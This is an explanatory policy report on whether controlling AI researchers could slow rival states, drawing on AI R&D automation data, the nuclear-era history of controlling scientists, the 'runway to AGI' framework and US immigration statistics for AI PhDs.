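| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
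| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Respondents to CSET's survey ranked compute first for the past decade and the number of researchers close to last. For the next decade, they ranked the number of researchers last. Anyone who cites the survey as evidence that talent was the bottleneck has to explain these rankings. The most likely explanation is that respondents valued skill, especially in finding better algorithms, far more than headcount. They may also have been biased. *The AI innovation race*, a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, relays CSET's warning that researchers might overstate their importance to future progress.

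The larger difficulty is that most respondents were academics, and few were training anything like GPT-3. Respondents who already used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough of it, and more often made it their first priority for extra money. Micah Musser, the report's lead author, wrote in The Hill that policy should respond to the whole field and not just to "a few important but anomalous language models". Musser thought a policy aimed only at chips would miss most AI research. That was a fair description of the field in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. But a government worried about the most dangerous systems would care mainly about those anomalous models, and the people closest to them were the ones who said they needed more compute.

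### AI systems that do research

All of this evidence rests on the assumption that only people can supply research skill, which was no longer true by 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company, which develops the AI model Claude, was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a six-level scale for tracking AI's role in AI development, from no involvement to complete autonomy, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. At the level just below autonomy, AI leads the work, completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in over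 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any of it.

To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Anthropic was therefore using its own models to grade their contribution. The figures also measure the share of tasks rather than the share of value, and the hardest decisions could be among the tasks that Claude did not lead.

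METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Most of the gain came from AI that helped researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

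These studies do not show whether AI can supply the judgement that made elite researchers valuable, or only the labour that supports it. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one part of that judgement, the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them, which they call experimental taste. They gave each AI model eight open-ended research problems, such as how to choose training data for a language model. The model being tested proposed experiments but could not write the code. A second AI, the same one in every run, carried out the experiments on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, and reported back. Each run could last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of the chip's time.

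Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each problem under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and the best attempt became the standard. If a model needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20 hours, its multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months.

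This is evidence that AI can replace some of what a skilled researcher does, and it also makes talent harder to distinguish from compute. A researcher with twice the experimental taste gets the same result in half the computing time, so this skill works like extra compute in the formula. A laboratory that lost its best experiment designer could replace that person with a model or with faster chips.

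The results are limited as evidence about research talent. The problems had quick feedback and answers that were easy to check, whereas much frontier research has neither. The models' final scores, regardless of speed, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, so TasteVal doesn't measure the ability to decide which problems deserve attention, which is part of research taste.

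### Fewer essential people, or none

As AI takes over researchers' work, the researchers can become more valuable until AI can do all of it, at which point their value collapses. Suppose AI took over 26% of a laboratory's work, with no need for supervision, and that the staff had been spending their time evenly across all of it. The same people could then do 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times as much. If AI took over 90%, they could do ten times as much, and losing any one of them would reduce output by ten times as much as before.

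Compute may limit a laboratory's progress however fast its researchers work, and forecasters disagree about how much. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputed an Anthropic estimate that implied labour would have to speed up about fortyfold to double the pace of progress. It guessed that fivefold would be enough, and interpreted a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about eightfold.

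These guesses can be fed into the production function, with faster labour counted as more talent, compute held fixed and both inputs weighted equally.

| Source of the guess | Speed-up in labour that doubles progress | Value of r that fits | Compute needed to offset the loss of half the talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5 times | −0.35 | 2.5 times as much |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands it | 8 times | −0.7 | 4 times as much |
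| Anthropic | about 40 times | −0.96 | 20 times as much |

Under all three guesses, talent and compute are hard to substitute for each other. This somewhat supports the view that withholding talent could hurt a rival, but it equally supports the case for withholding chips, because the two inputs play the same role in the formula. The guesses also differ by a factor of eight on how much compute a rival would need to recover, so nobody could tell a government with much confidence how long the damage would last.

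A state that cannot hire enough AI researchers can use some of its compute to run AI systems that do their work, which makes up part of the shortage without recruiting from abroad. For now, it would still need people to choose the problems and supervise the results. Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI develops its own successors and only compute limits the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In that scenario, whoever controlled the chips would also control the supply of researchers.

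## What nuclear history suggested about controlling scientists

Between the 1940s and the 1990s, governments tried to control nuclear physicists by recruiting, isolating, censoring and capturing them, and by paying them to stay in their home countries. Several writers on AI have drawn on this history, mostly for lessons about secrecy, arms races and treaties. Few discussed restricting researchers, but the nuclear episodes are the best available evidence of what such restrictions can achieve.

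### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The first attempt came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist. In 1933, soon after fleeing to England, he began to think about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each nucleus that reacts sets off others. He patented the idea the next year and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists responded coolly, according to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976). They thought the chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the version Szilard then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

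In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. Szilard, who had moved to New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep work on the question secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Dafoe used this recollection in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019) to contrast caution in science with caution in policy.

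By early April, Szilard and his friends had nearly succeeded. Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold back a paper, and a rival group in Washington had promised to cooperate. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States. Authors would send him their papers as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but he would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

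Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join, and the refusal of one well-equipped laboratory was enough to defeat the agreement. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group could hardly believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia, and they stood to lose credit and funding if someone else published first. On 22 April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research.

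A second attempt succeeded in the summer of 1940, as France fell. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send every fission paper to a committee before printing it. The committee held back the sensitive ones, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research without government help. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had yet to make their names.

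The results that physicists withheld included a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and would therefore work well in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong, so they gave up on carbon and used heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

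Katja Grace was more cautious in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. She asked whether Szilard's story held lessons for people who foresee a dangerous technology years in advance. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. His patent neither kept the technology secret nor alerted the military.

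Szilard and Breit controlled the publication of papers but did not restrict physicists' movements. This was practical because few laboratories could do the experiments and one editor's office handled most American papers. Nobody had similar control over AI papers in the 2010s, when researchers routinely posted their own work online.

Censorship could also reveal that a secret project existed. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched American and British journals in a library for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. Without any help from spies, he inferred that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. His letter's influence is hard to judge, since Soviet intelligence had learned of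 Western bomb research by September 1941, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995).

### Isolation and compartmentalisation in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, controlled its scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, had them design the bomb at Los Alamos, a remote site in New Mexico where the army censored their mail and restricted their travel. He also compartmentalised the work, telling people only what they needed to know for their jobs.

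The Manhattan Project's founders greatly underestimated how many people they would need. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered about 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Some of the increase came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, but much of it came from practical tasks that had looked easy. For example, the staff had to cast explosives in precise shapes without cracks or bubbles, which nobody had needed to do before. The laboratory also hired an entomologist, because biologists were good at handling tiny samples.

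Anyone who had tried to stop the Manhattan Project in 1942 by tracking the elite physicists would have missed nearly all the people who went on to build the bomb. But a few individuals were very hard to replace. The plutonium bomb worked by implosion, in which explosives compress a core from all sides, and the Los Alamos physicists at first approached this too mathematically. Most of the simple physical insights reportedly came from discussions with Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid flow.

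Groves's secrecy rules also limited what scientists could say about policy. In 1945 many people at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, were willing to sign a petition that raised moral objections to using the bomb. The military stopped the petition from circulating there, saying it implied that a usable weapon existed, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Groves had once wanted to imprison Szilard as a security risk, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, prevented it.

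None of these measures stopped Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. He worked on the core of the plutonium bomb and on its initiator, the part that supplies the first neutrons. In June 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb and a sketch with measurements. Compartmentalisation did little against someone whose job covered the most sensitive parts of the design, and Oppenheimer had in any case persuaded Groves to let scientists inside Los Alamos talk fairly freely. Williams explains in *The Fuchs Case* that Fuchs went undetected until 1949, when American codebreakers read one of his reports in old Soviet messages. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

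Knowledge also left Los Alamos with people who were not spies. In 1946 the US Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. The British scientists had agreed to leave their written records behind, but back home they helped compile a working manual on the bomb from memory. Fuchs was especially helpful because he had memorised so much for the Soviet Union, and he had also removed some documents.

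The United States later controlled access to nuclear secrets through formal clearances. A reviewer in Inference recalls that by 1957 nobody could work in a technical division at Los Alamos without the highest clearance, and that the FBI interviewed the reviewer's friends and neighbours for his. Clearances may keep unreliable people out of a laboratory, but they don't stop people elsewhere from working out the same things. In 1945 and 1946, for example, a group of physicists in Pennsylvania started from the official public report on the bomb and reasoned their way into areas that the government had left out for security. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how they then compiled their seminar notes into a book.

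### Why Fuchs's blueprint was not enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, which documents alone cannot convey. Their cases included the Soviet Union, which had the documents Fuchs handed over but still took four years to copy the American bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, said that his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments despite having Fuchs's information. He asked for 70 people to staff the first weapons laboratory, and an official wondered why he needed so many. He turned out to need many times that number. The scientists knew the physics but had little experience of manufacturing, and in 1948 the government brought in a mechanical engineer, General Dukhov, to take charge of it.

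MacKenzie compares several national programmes. In the table below, "personal contact" means that some of the designers had worked on an earlier successful bomb.

| Country | Start of development | First test | Years | Personal contact | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
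| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The table supports the claim that copying is hard, but gives much less support to the idea that experienced people make it easy. Britain had more than 20 veterans of Los Alamos, but it took as long as France and a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. MacKenzie attributes the delay partly to other British institutions that were slow to release skilled staff, and partly to a lack of resources for making fissile material. The veterans' knowledge also had gaps. They could list the parts of the bomb clearly, but none knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode.

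A more basic problem with the comparison is that the times include building reactors and producing plutonium or enriched uranium. A country without fissile material cannot test a bomb, however skilled its designers, so these times cannot show how long a shortage of experts would have delayed a test.

The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, is a cleaner test because it did not have to build a nuclear industry first. Its staff had full access to the documents at Los Alamos, but few had designed weapons before, and relations between the laboratories were bad. Livermore's first two bombs, in 1953, were embarrassing failures, and it had no successful test until 1955. Inexperience may explain the failures, but Livermore had also deliberately chosen an untried design. The first tests of the other countries in the table all seem to have succeeded, which MacKenzie concedes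 is evidence against the strongest version of his argument.

Livermore later ran an experiment on the same question, recruiting three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons design to design a bomb from public information. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the aim was to find out whether a few capable newcomers could produce a credible design for a small country. The recruits submitted written descriptions of any test they wanted to run, and experienced designers calculated what would have happened. The recruits produced a credible design, but they had expert help in evaluating their ideas and never had to cast an explosive or machine plutonium.

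The evidence suggests that a country can design a basic bomb without recruiting anyone who has done it before, but needs years of engineering to build one. Advanced weapons depend more on experienced judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American designers and reported an estimate that only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced. They argued that if such people retired without successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons, and anyone who wanted them back would have to relearn the skills almost from scratch.

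This is the strongest argument in the nuclear literature for controlling people. Even so, control would only delay a determined state, which can recreate the missing skill by trial and error. In the cases above, this took years, largely because the experiments were dangerous and the materials scarce. An AI developer can repeat a failed training run as soon as computing time is available, so missing skill might take less time to recreate.

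### German and Soviet weapons scientists

At the end of the war in Europe, the Allies tried to control scientists by capturing them. An American intelligence unit, the Alsos Mission, tracked down Germany's leading nuclear physicists. The British then held ten of them, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge fitted with hidden microphones. This kept the Germans away from the Soviet Union and let the British hear how little the Germans knew about building a bomb. The United States also recruited more than 1,600 German specialists in Operation Paperclip, though it mainly wanted experts in fields such as rocketry.

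The Soviet Union found useful people among the scientists who were left. Nikolaus Riehl, an industrial chemist, helped Soviet factories produce pure uranium metal for reactors. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, worked on a centrifuge for enriching uranium. Neither had a reputation close to Heisenberg's, and a list of elite German physicists would probably have omitted both.

Zippe's later career also shows how hard it is to contain expertise once the expert can travel. The Soviet Union let him go in 1956. He rebuilt the centrifuge from memory at the University of Virginia, and European companies developed the design further. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer employed in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

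In the 1950s, the Soviet Union let its experts travel to China but restricted what they could say. It sent two weapons designers, and MacKenzie reports that their hosts remembered them as "mute monks" who would read but not speak. When the Soviet Union withdrew its experts in 1960, the two left behind shredded papers on implosion that the Chinese managed to read. China tested a bomb four years later.

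After the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists had little or no pay, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. A similar centre followed in Kyiv. The centres gave scientists grants for civilian research at their own institutes rather than forbidding them to leave.

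There is some evidence that Western grants helped. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists for *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and scientists who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. However, scientists who would consider such a job might not take it. One question raised in a *Physics Today* article was where countries such as Iran could have found their nuclear workforce if they had not been recruiting unemployed Soviet weapons designers. If few of those designers wanted to go, the grants may have prevented less than their supporters hoped.

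The centres also depended on the consent of the scientists and the Russian government. A scientist could accept a grant and still do weapons work for Russia, and Russia could end the arrangement, as it did by withdrawing from the Moscow centre in the 2010s. Paying people to stay is gentler than confining them and probably easier to sustain, but it becomes expensive if others are willing to outbid the grants, as technology companies would have been for AI researchers.

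### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

In March 1946, consultants to the US State Department produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the first detailed plan for the international control of nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer wrote much of it. The consultants had just seen how much the bomb had depended on scientists, but they based their plan on controlling materials and facilities.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that sending inspectors to national plants would not be enough. It proposed that a new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and other sources of fissile material and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations with fuel from the Authority. The Authority would spread its own plants across several countries so that no single country could seize them all if the agreement collapsed.

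This plan depended heavily on scientists who were willing to work for the Authority, an international body. The Authority would do its own advanced research, including research on weapons, partly because inspectors without such knowledge would not recognise new threats. The plan did not try to register physicists or stop them from travelling.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Baruch Plan would have removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, and it threatened violators with swift punishment. It also asked the Soviet Union to reveal its resources at the outset, while the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet Union proposed an immediate ban on nuclear weapons instead, and the negotiations had failed by the end of the year.

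Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the Baruch Plan for lessons about AI. They found that drastic proposals can win serious support when people are frightened enough, but that the support can be short-lived. They judged that the plan had so many problems that it would probably have failed for several independent reasons. They also warned that this is a single case, and that different decisions could have changed it.

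Zaidi and Dafoe thought scientists mattered mainly as advocates and advisers. They argue that the group behind the Acheson-Lilienthal plan could not have written it without Oppenheimer, because its other members knew little about atomic energy. Scientists also predicted the end of the American monopoly better than Groves did. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior science officials, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves persuaded President Truman that the monopoly would last much longer, and used secrecy rules to keep scientists who disagreed from making their case.

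Secrecy confused even the military. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had about seven at the end of that year. A government that isolated its AI researchers to stop knowledge from spreading could expect similar mistakes, because the people who understood the technology best would find it hardest to correct them.

Zaidi and Dafoe also listed reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear technology. Private companies develop most AI, research is more public and international, and the technology already has great economic value. Nuclear developments are easier to verify from outside, and governments can control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry. Their paper does not propose controlling AI researchers, and its account of the Baruch Plan offers little support for doing so.

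### Bostrom on watching researchers

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, came closer to treating researchers as people a government could monitor. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he discussed how a state might discover a project to build machines far more intelligent than people. Such a project might need only a small team and ordinary computers, so satellites would be much less useful for finding it than for finding a uranium plant.

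Bostrom pointed out that capable AI researchers usually leave traces, such as published papers, conference talks, posts on internet forums and degrees from leading departments. An intelligence agency could use these traces to identify researchers and map their contacts, then watch for signs that they had joined a secret project. Flerov happened to notice that a group of physicists had stopped publishing, but an agency could look for such gaps all the time.

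The idea has limits. Bostrom acknowledged that a project designed to be secret from the start would be harder to find, and that an ordinary software company could serve as a front. The project's organisers could avoid well-known researchers, or tell them to keep publishing on harmless subjects. Researchers also stop publishing for innocent reasons, so the agency would face false alarms. Bostrom was writing about how one government might learn what others were doing. A treaty would demand much more, because every party would have to accept the evidence.

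### Levin and Maas on the runway to AGI

Levin and Maas, in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), asked when a government might decide to launch a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as people at every kind of thinking. They compared the path to AGI with a runway. A field reaches the runway when it has made the main theoretical breakthroughs and understands the remaining problems well enough for a huge engineering effort, which they called a sprint, to solve them within a few years.

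A large research project would waste money if it started too early. Levin and Maas thought that the United States could have spent 40% of its gross domestic product (GDP) on military nuclear physics in 1932 and still not had a bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew how to divide the task into parts to fund, such as enriching uranium or shaping the explosives.

They used the term "surface area" for how easily many people can work on a problem at once. A problem with a small surface area needs a few top thinkers to produce a series of insights, each building on the last. A problem with a large surface area breaks into well-defined parts that separate teams can handle at the same time.

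Suppose a field has ten years of work left at its present size. If eight of those years are steps that must be done in sequence, and the other two can be divided among more people, a tenfold increase in staff shortens the total to 8.2 years. If the proportions are reversed, the total falls to 2.8 years. These made-up numbers illustrate why a government might sensibly ignore AGI for years and then suddenly want to spend a fortune on it.

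Levin and Maas estimated the cost of a sprint from two earlier ones, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme to land people on the moon. At its peak, each took about 0.4% of American GDP, a share worth roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. The most expensive scientific projects without the same strategic urgency cost far less. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor funded by several countries, averaged just under $2 billion a year, and the computing to train GPT-3 cost an estimated $12 million. With $80 billion, a government could have paid for more than 6,000 such training runs.

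They thought that private companies effectively could not afford spending on this scale, so only a few rich states could attempt it. But in January 2025 Microsoft alone said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. A government waiting for another government to start a sprint could therefore have been watching the wrong organisations.

Levin and Maas proposed six signals that the field was getting close to the runway.

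| Signal | What would suggest that a sprint could work |
|---|---|
| Roadmapped sub-problems | Researchers can list separate problems whose solutions would add up to AGI |
| Production function | They can estimate how much progress a given amount of compute, data or other resources will buy |
| Capital intensiveness | Progress depends more on hardware and software than on new scientific discoveries |
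| Parallelism | There are several ways round each likely obstacle, and teams can try them simultaneously |
| Feedback speed | Researchers quickly find out whether an idea works |
| Behaviour of key actors | A laboratory suddenly attracts much more money, or a government becomes more secretive or nationalistic about AI |

The third signal bears most directly on talent. Money can buy as much hardware as the market will supply, but Levin and Maas wrote that hiring twice as many PhD researchers does not reliably produce twice as many theoretical advances. A field that still needs such advances is therefore hard to accelerate, but a government can buy progress once the field mostly needs equipment and engineering.

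Levin and Maas's argument implies that withholding elite researchers from a rival would be least effective when governments most wanted to do it, though their paper did not discuss this. Before the runway, the whole field may depend on a few brilliant people, so losing one could matter a great deal. But at that stage few governments expect AGI soon enough to act, and nobody can be sure which researcher will have the crucial idea. On the runway, governments care very much, but the work has become easier to divide among competent engineers.

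The Manhattan Project offers some support for the idea that controlling scientists works best early in a programme. Szilard and Breit's censorship of a few laboratories mattered in 1940, when a single measurement could send a national programme in the wrong direction. By 1945 Los Alamos employed thousands of people. Specialists such as Taylor were still important, but someone trying to stop the project would have done better to cut off its uranium.

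A sprint for AGI would share the Manhattan Project's enormous funding and strategic urgency, but Levin and Maas argued that it would not have to bring scientists together in one place, as at Los Alamos, because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than physics did. A government could secretly support private companies and spread the work over many locations. Researchers might keep working in their usual offices, so an inspector looking for scientists who had moved to a remote laboratory might not find any.

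Some doubt that scientists can be spread out so easily. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), a blog post about the Manhattan Project, credits the project's success to a "critical mass" of talented people exchanging ideas. If AI research also benefits from such density, a sprint that scattered its staff would be slower. Video calls and shared code presumably make the slowdown smaller than it would have been in 1943, but neither the post nor Levin and Maas measured it.

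Reaching the runway would also make an international agreement harder to keep. While AGI looks remote, a state gains little by breaking a promise to cooperate. Once it seems possible to reach AGI in a few years by sprinting, each state may reason that its rivals could sprint too, and start first even if it would prefer that nobody did. Levin and Maas feared that this change could come suddenly and lead governments to rush past safety problems. They also expected that governments might change their immigration rules and export controls, which would disrupt research elsewhere.

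The 2020 paper "Roadmap to a Roadmap" argued that the field had most likely not reached the "runway", the stage at which the path to AGI is clear enough for a Manhattan Project-like effort to speed up its development greatly. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, and there were no credible rumours of a secret government project. But the paper took seriously the possibility that developers could reach AGI by scaling up systems like GPT-3, in which case the sprint towards it could already have begun.

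### The case against the comparison

Many people had called for a Manhattan Project for AI, including Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Martin and Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that the comparison was mostly bad. Levin and Maas cited them for the point that basic research on AGI was much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the Manhattan Project.

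Physicists working on the atomic bomb had settled the essential theory of fission by about the summer of 1942, according to Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project*, and the largest remaining obstacle was separating uranium isotopes. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos, remembered the Manhattan Project as mostly engineering. Its director, Leslie Groves, knew what he was trying to build and could hire people for specific tasks. In 2019 nobody could have given an equally clear description of the steps to AGI, so a government would not have known which researchers to gather, or which ones to keep from its rivals.

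Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared AI with nuclear weapons in military strategy. He thought the comparison useful but incomplete, because nuclear weapons left the decision to use force with humans, whereas AI might take over some of those decisions. That could make AI the more revolutionary technology. Levin and Maas also drew on Payne for the contrast between open AI research and the secret, centrally coordinated work of the Manhattan Project. AI researchers worked for many employers, changed jobs freely and shared their results, while the wartime physicists worked for one government on one weapon.

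Levin and Maas agreed that both objections described the field in 2020, but replied that neither difference had to last. Nuclear physics had also been open and immature in the early 1930s, and within about ten years it had a clear engineering problem and almost complete secrecy. AI could change in the same way if researchers found a reliable route to AGI and governments or companies decided to hide it.

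Part of this has since happened. Leading American laboratories publish much less about their best systems than they did in the 2010s, and scaling laws have given developers a partial version of the production function on Levin and Maas's list. These changes make the comparison with the Manhattan Project stronger than it was in 2019, but they also make researchers harder to control from outside, because secrecy hides what they are working on and a clearer engineering path makes developers less dependent on any particular researcher.

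## Immigration policy as a way to attract and keep researchers

Many studies of AI talent published before 2023 ended with advice about immigration, most of it addressed to the United States. In *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (2019), Zwetsloot and his co-authors at CSET reported that about two-thirds of the graduate students in AI-related programmes at American universities came from abroad. The number of domestic students had not grown since 1990. Immigration rules therefore strongly influenced how many researchers the country could keep.

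### A student's path through the American system

An Indian student who finished a PhD in machine learning at an American university in 2019 might have come on an F-1 student visa, which required her to satisfy a consular officer that she planned to go home afterwards. If she later decided to stay, she would have needed permission to work, then a work visa and eventually permanent residency, and the United States could have lost her at any of these points.

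Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign graduates take a job related to their subject while still on a student visa. It lasts for up to 12 months at each level of education, and graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) can add another 24, according to *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). In *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed people with American AI doctorates and found that 58 of 69 non-citizens working in the United States had been on OPT at some point. But OPT rested on regulations, not on an act of Congress, and in 2019 opponents were challenging it in court.

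To stay longer, she would usually need an H-1B, the main visa for skilled jobs, which an employer had to apply for. Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) reports that the United States issues 65,000 of these a year and another 20,000 to people with advanced degrees. Applications usually exceeded that number, so the government held a lottery every spring. The STEM extension could improve her chances by giving her more entries. If each entry had an even chance of success, an invented figure for illustration, three years of OPT would let her enter three times, with a one-in-eight chance of losing every time. With only the basic 12 months, she might enter just once, with a one-in-two chance of losing.

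People who lost the H-1B lottery could sometimes stay by other routes. Universities could sponsor H-1B workers outside the cap, and the O-1 visa was open to people of "extraordinary ability", which officials judged from evidence such as publications, patents and major awards. A researcher with several papers at leading conferences had a reasonable case for an O-1, but a talented engineer with no publications would have found it much harder to get one. The lottery was therefore probably a bigger obstacle for people whom conference-based counts miss.

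The longest delay came at the last step, getting a green card, which gives permanent residency. An employer could sponsor a researcher, but the United States limits the share of green cards that can go to people from any one country, whatever its population. Huang and Arnold, in CSET's *Immigration Policy and the Global Competition for AI Talent* (2020), put the wait for Indian nationals at 89 years. CSET's 2019 report cited an estimate of about 50 years for an Indian with an AI doctorate. Chinese applicants could expect to wait more than a decade, according to a Cato Institute calculation that Dobberstein reported in The Register.

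The 89-year figure reflects how far applications outnumber the places available each year, not a wait that anyone would complete. For the student, the backlog meant that her status might remain temporary for her whole career. She would need new sponsorship to change employers or even take a different position. Founding a company was harder still, because the United States had no suitable visa for entrepreneurs.

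### How many stayed

CSET collected career histories for 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities and analysed 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals, along with several surveys. About 90% of the international PhD graduates took a job in the United States after finishing, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. CSET found no sign that these rates had fallen recently, although many people believed they had.

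Stay rates were above 90% for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75% for Europeans. The groups who faced the longest green card queues left least often, which suggests that the queues were not the main reason for leaving. A likely explanation is that graduates from India or Iran would have given up more by going home than Europeans, who could return to research jobs closer to the American standard. The private sector was a particular attraction, with about 60% of the graduates going to companies and most of the others staying in universities.

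The large majority of graduates who left went to American allies and partners such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, while less than 20% went to China. If under 20% of all graduates left within five years, then China received fewer than 4% of the total. American universities produced about 3,000 international PhDs in AI-related fields each year, so at these rates China would have gained fewer than 120 people from each year's class.

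Much less was known about master's students. American universities awarded about 44,000 master's degrees a year to international students in AI-related fields, nearly 15 times the number of PhDs, but no government survey followed these graduates into work. In an article for the political science site Good Authority, Zwetsloot suggested extending the annual surveys of new PhDs to cover them as a cheap remedy. Master's graduates matter less for a count of elite researchers, but an AI laboratory also needs engineers, many of whom stop at a master's degree.

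Visa rules seemed to affect which jobs people took as well as whether they stayed. Among graduates who entered the private sector, more than 40% of Americans worked at small companies, compared with less than 20% of international graduates. Small companies often found sponsorship too expensive and too slow. A researcher who would have joined a startup might therefore go to a large company instead, which would not change the national stay rate.

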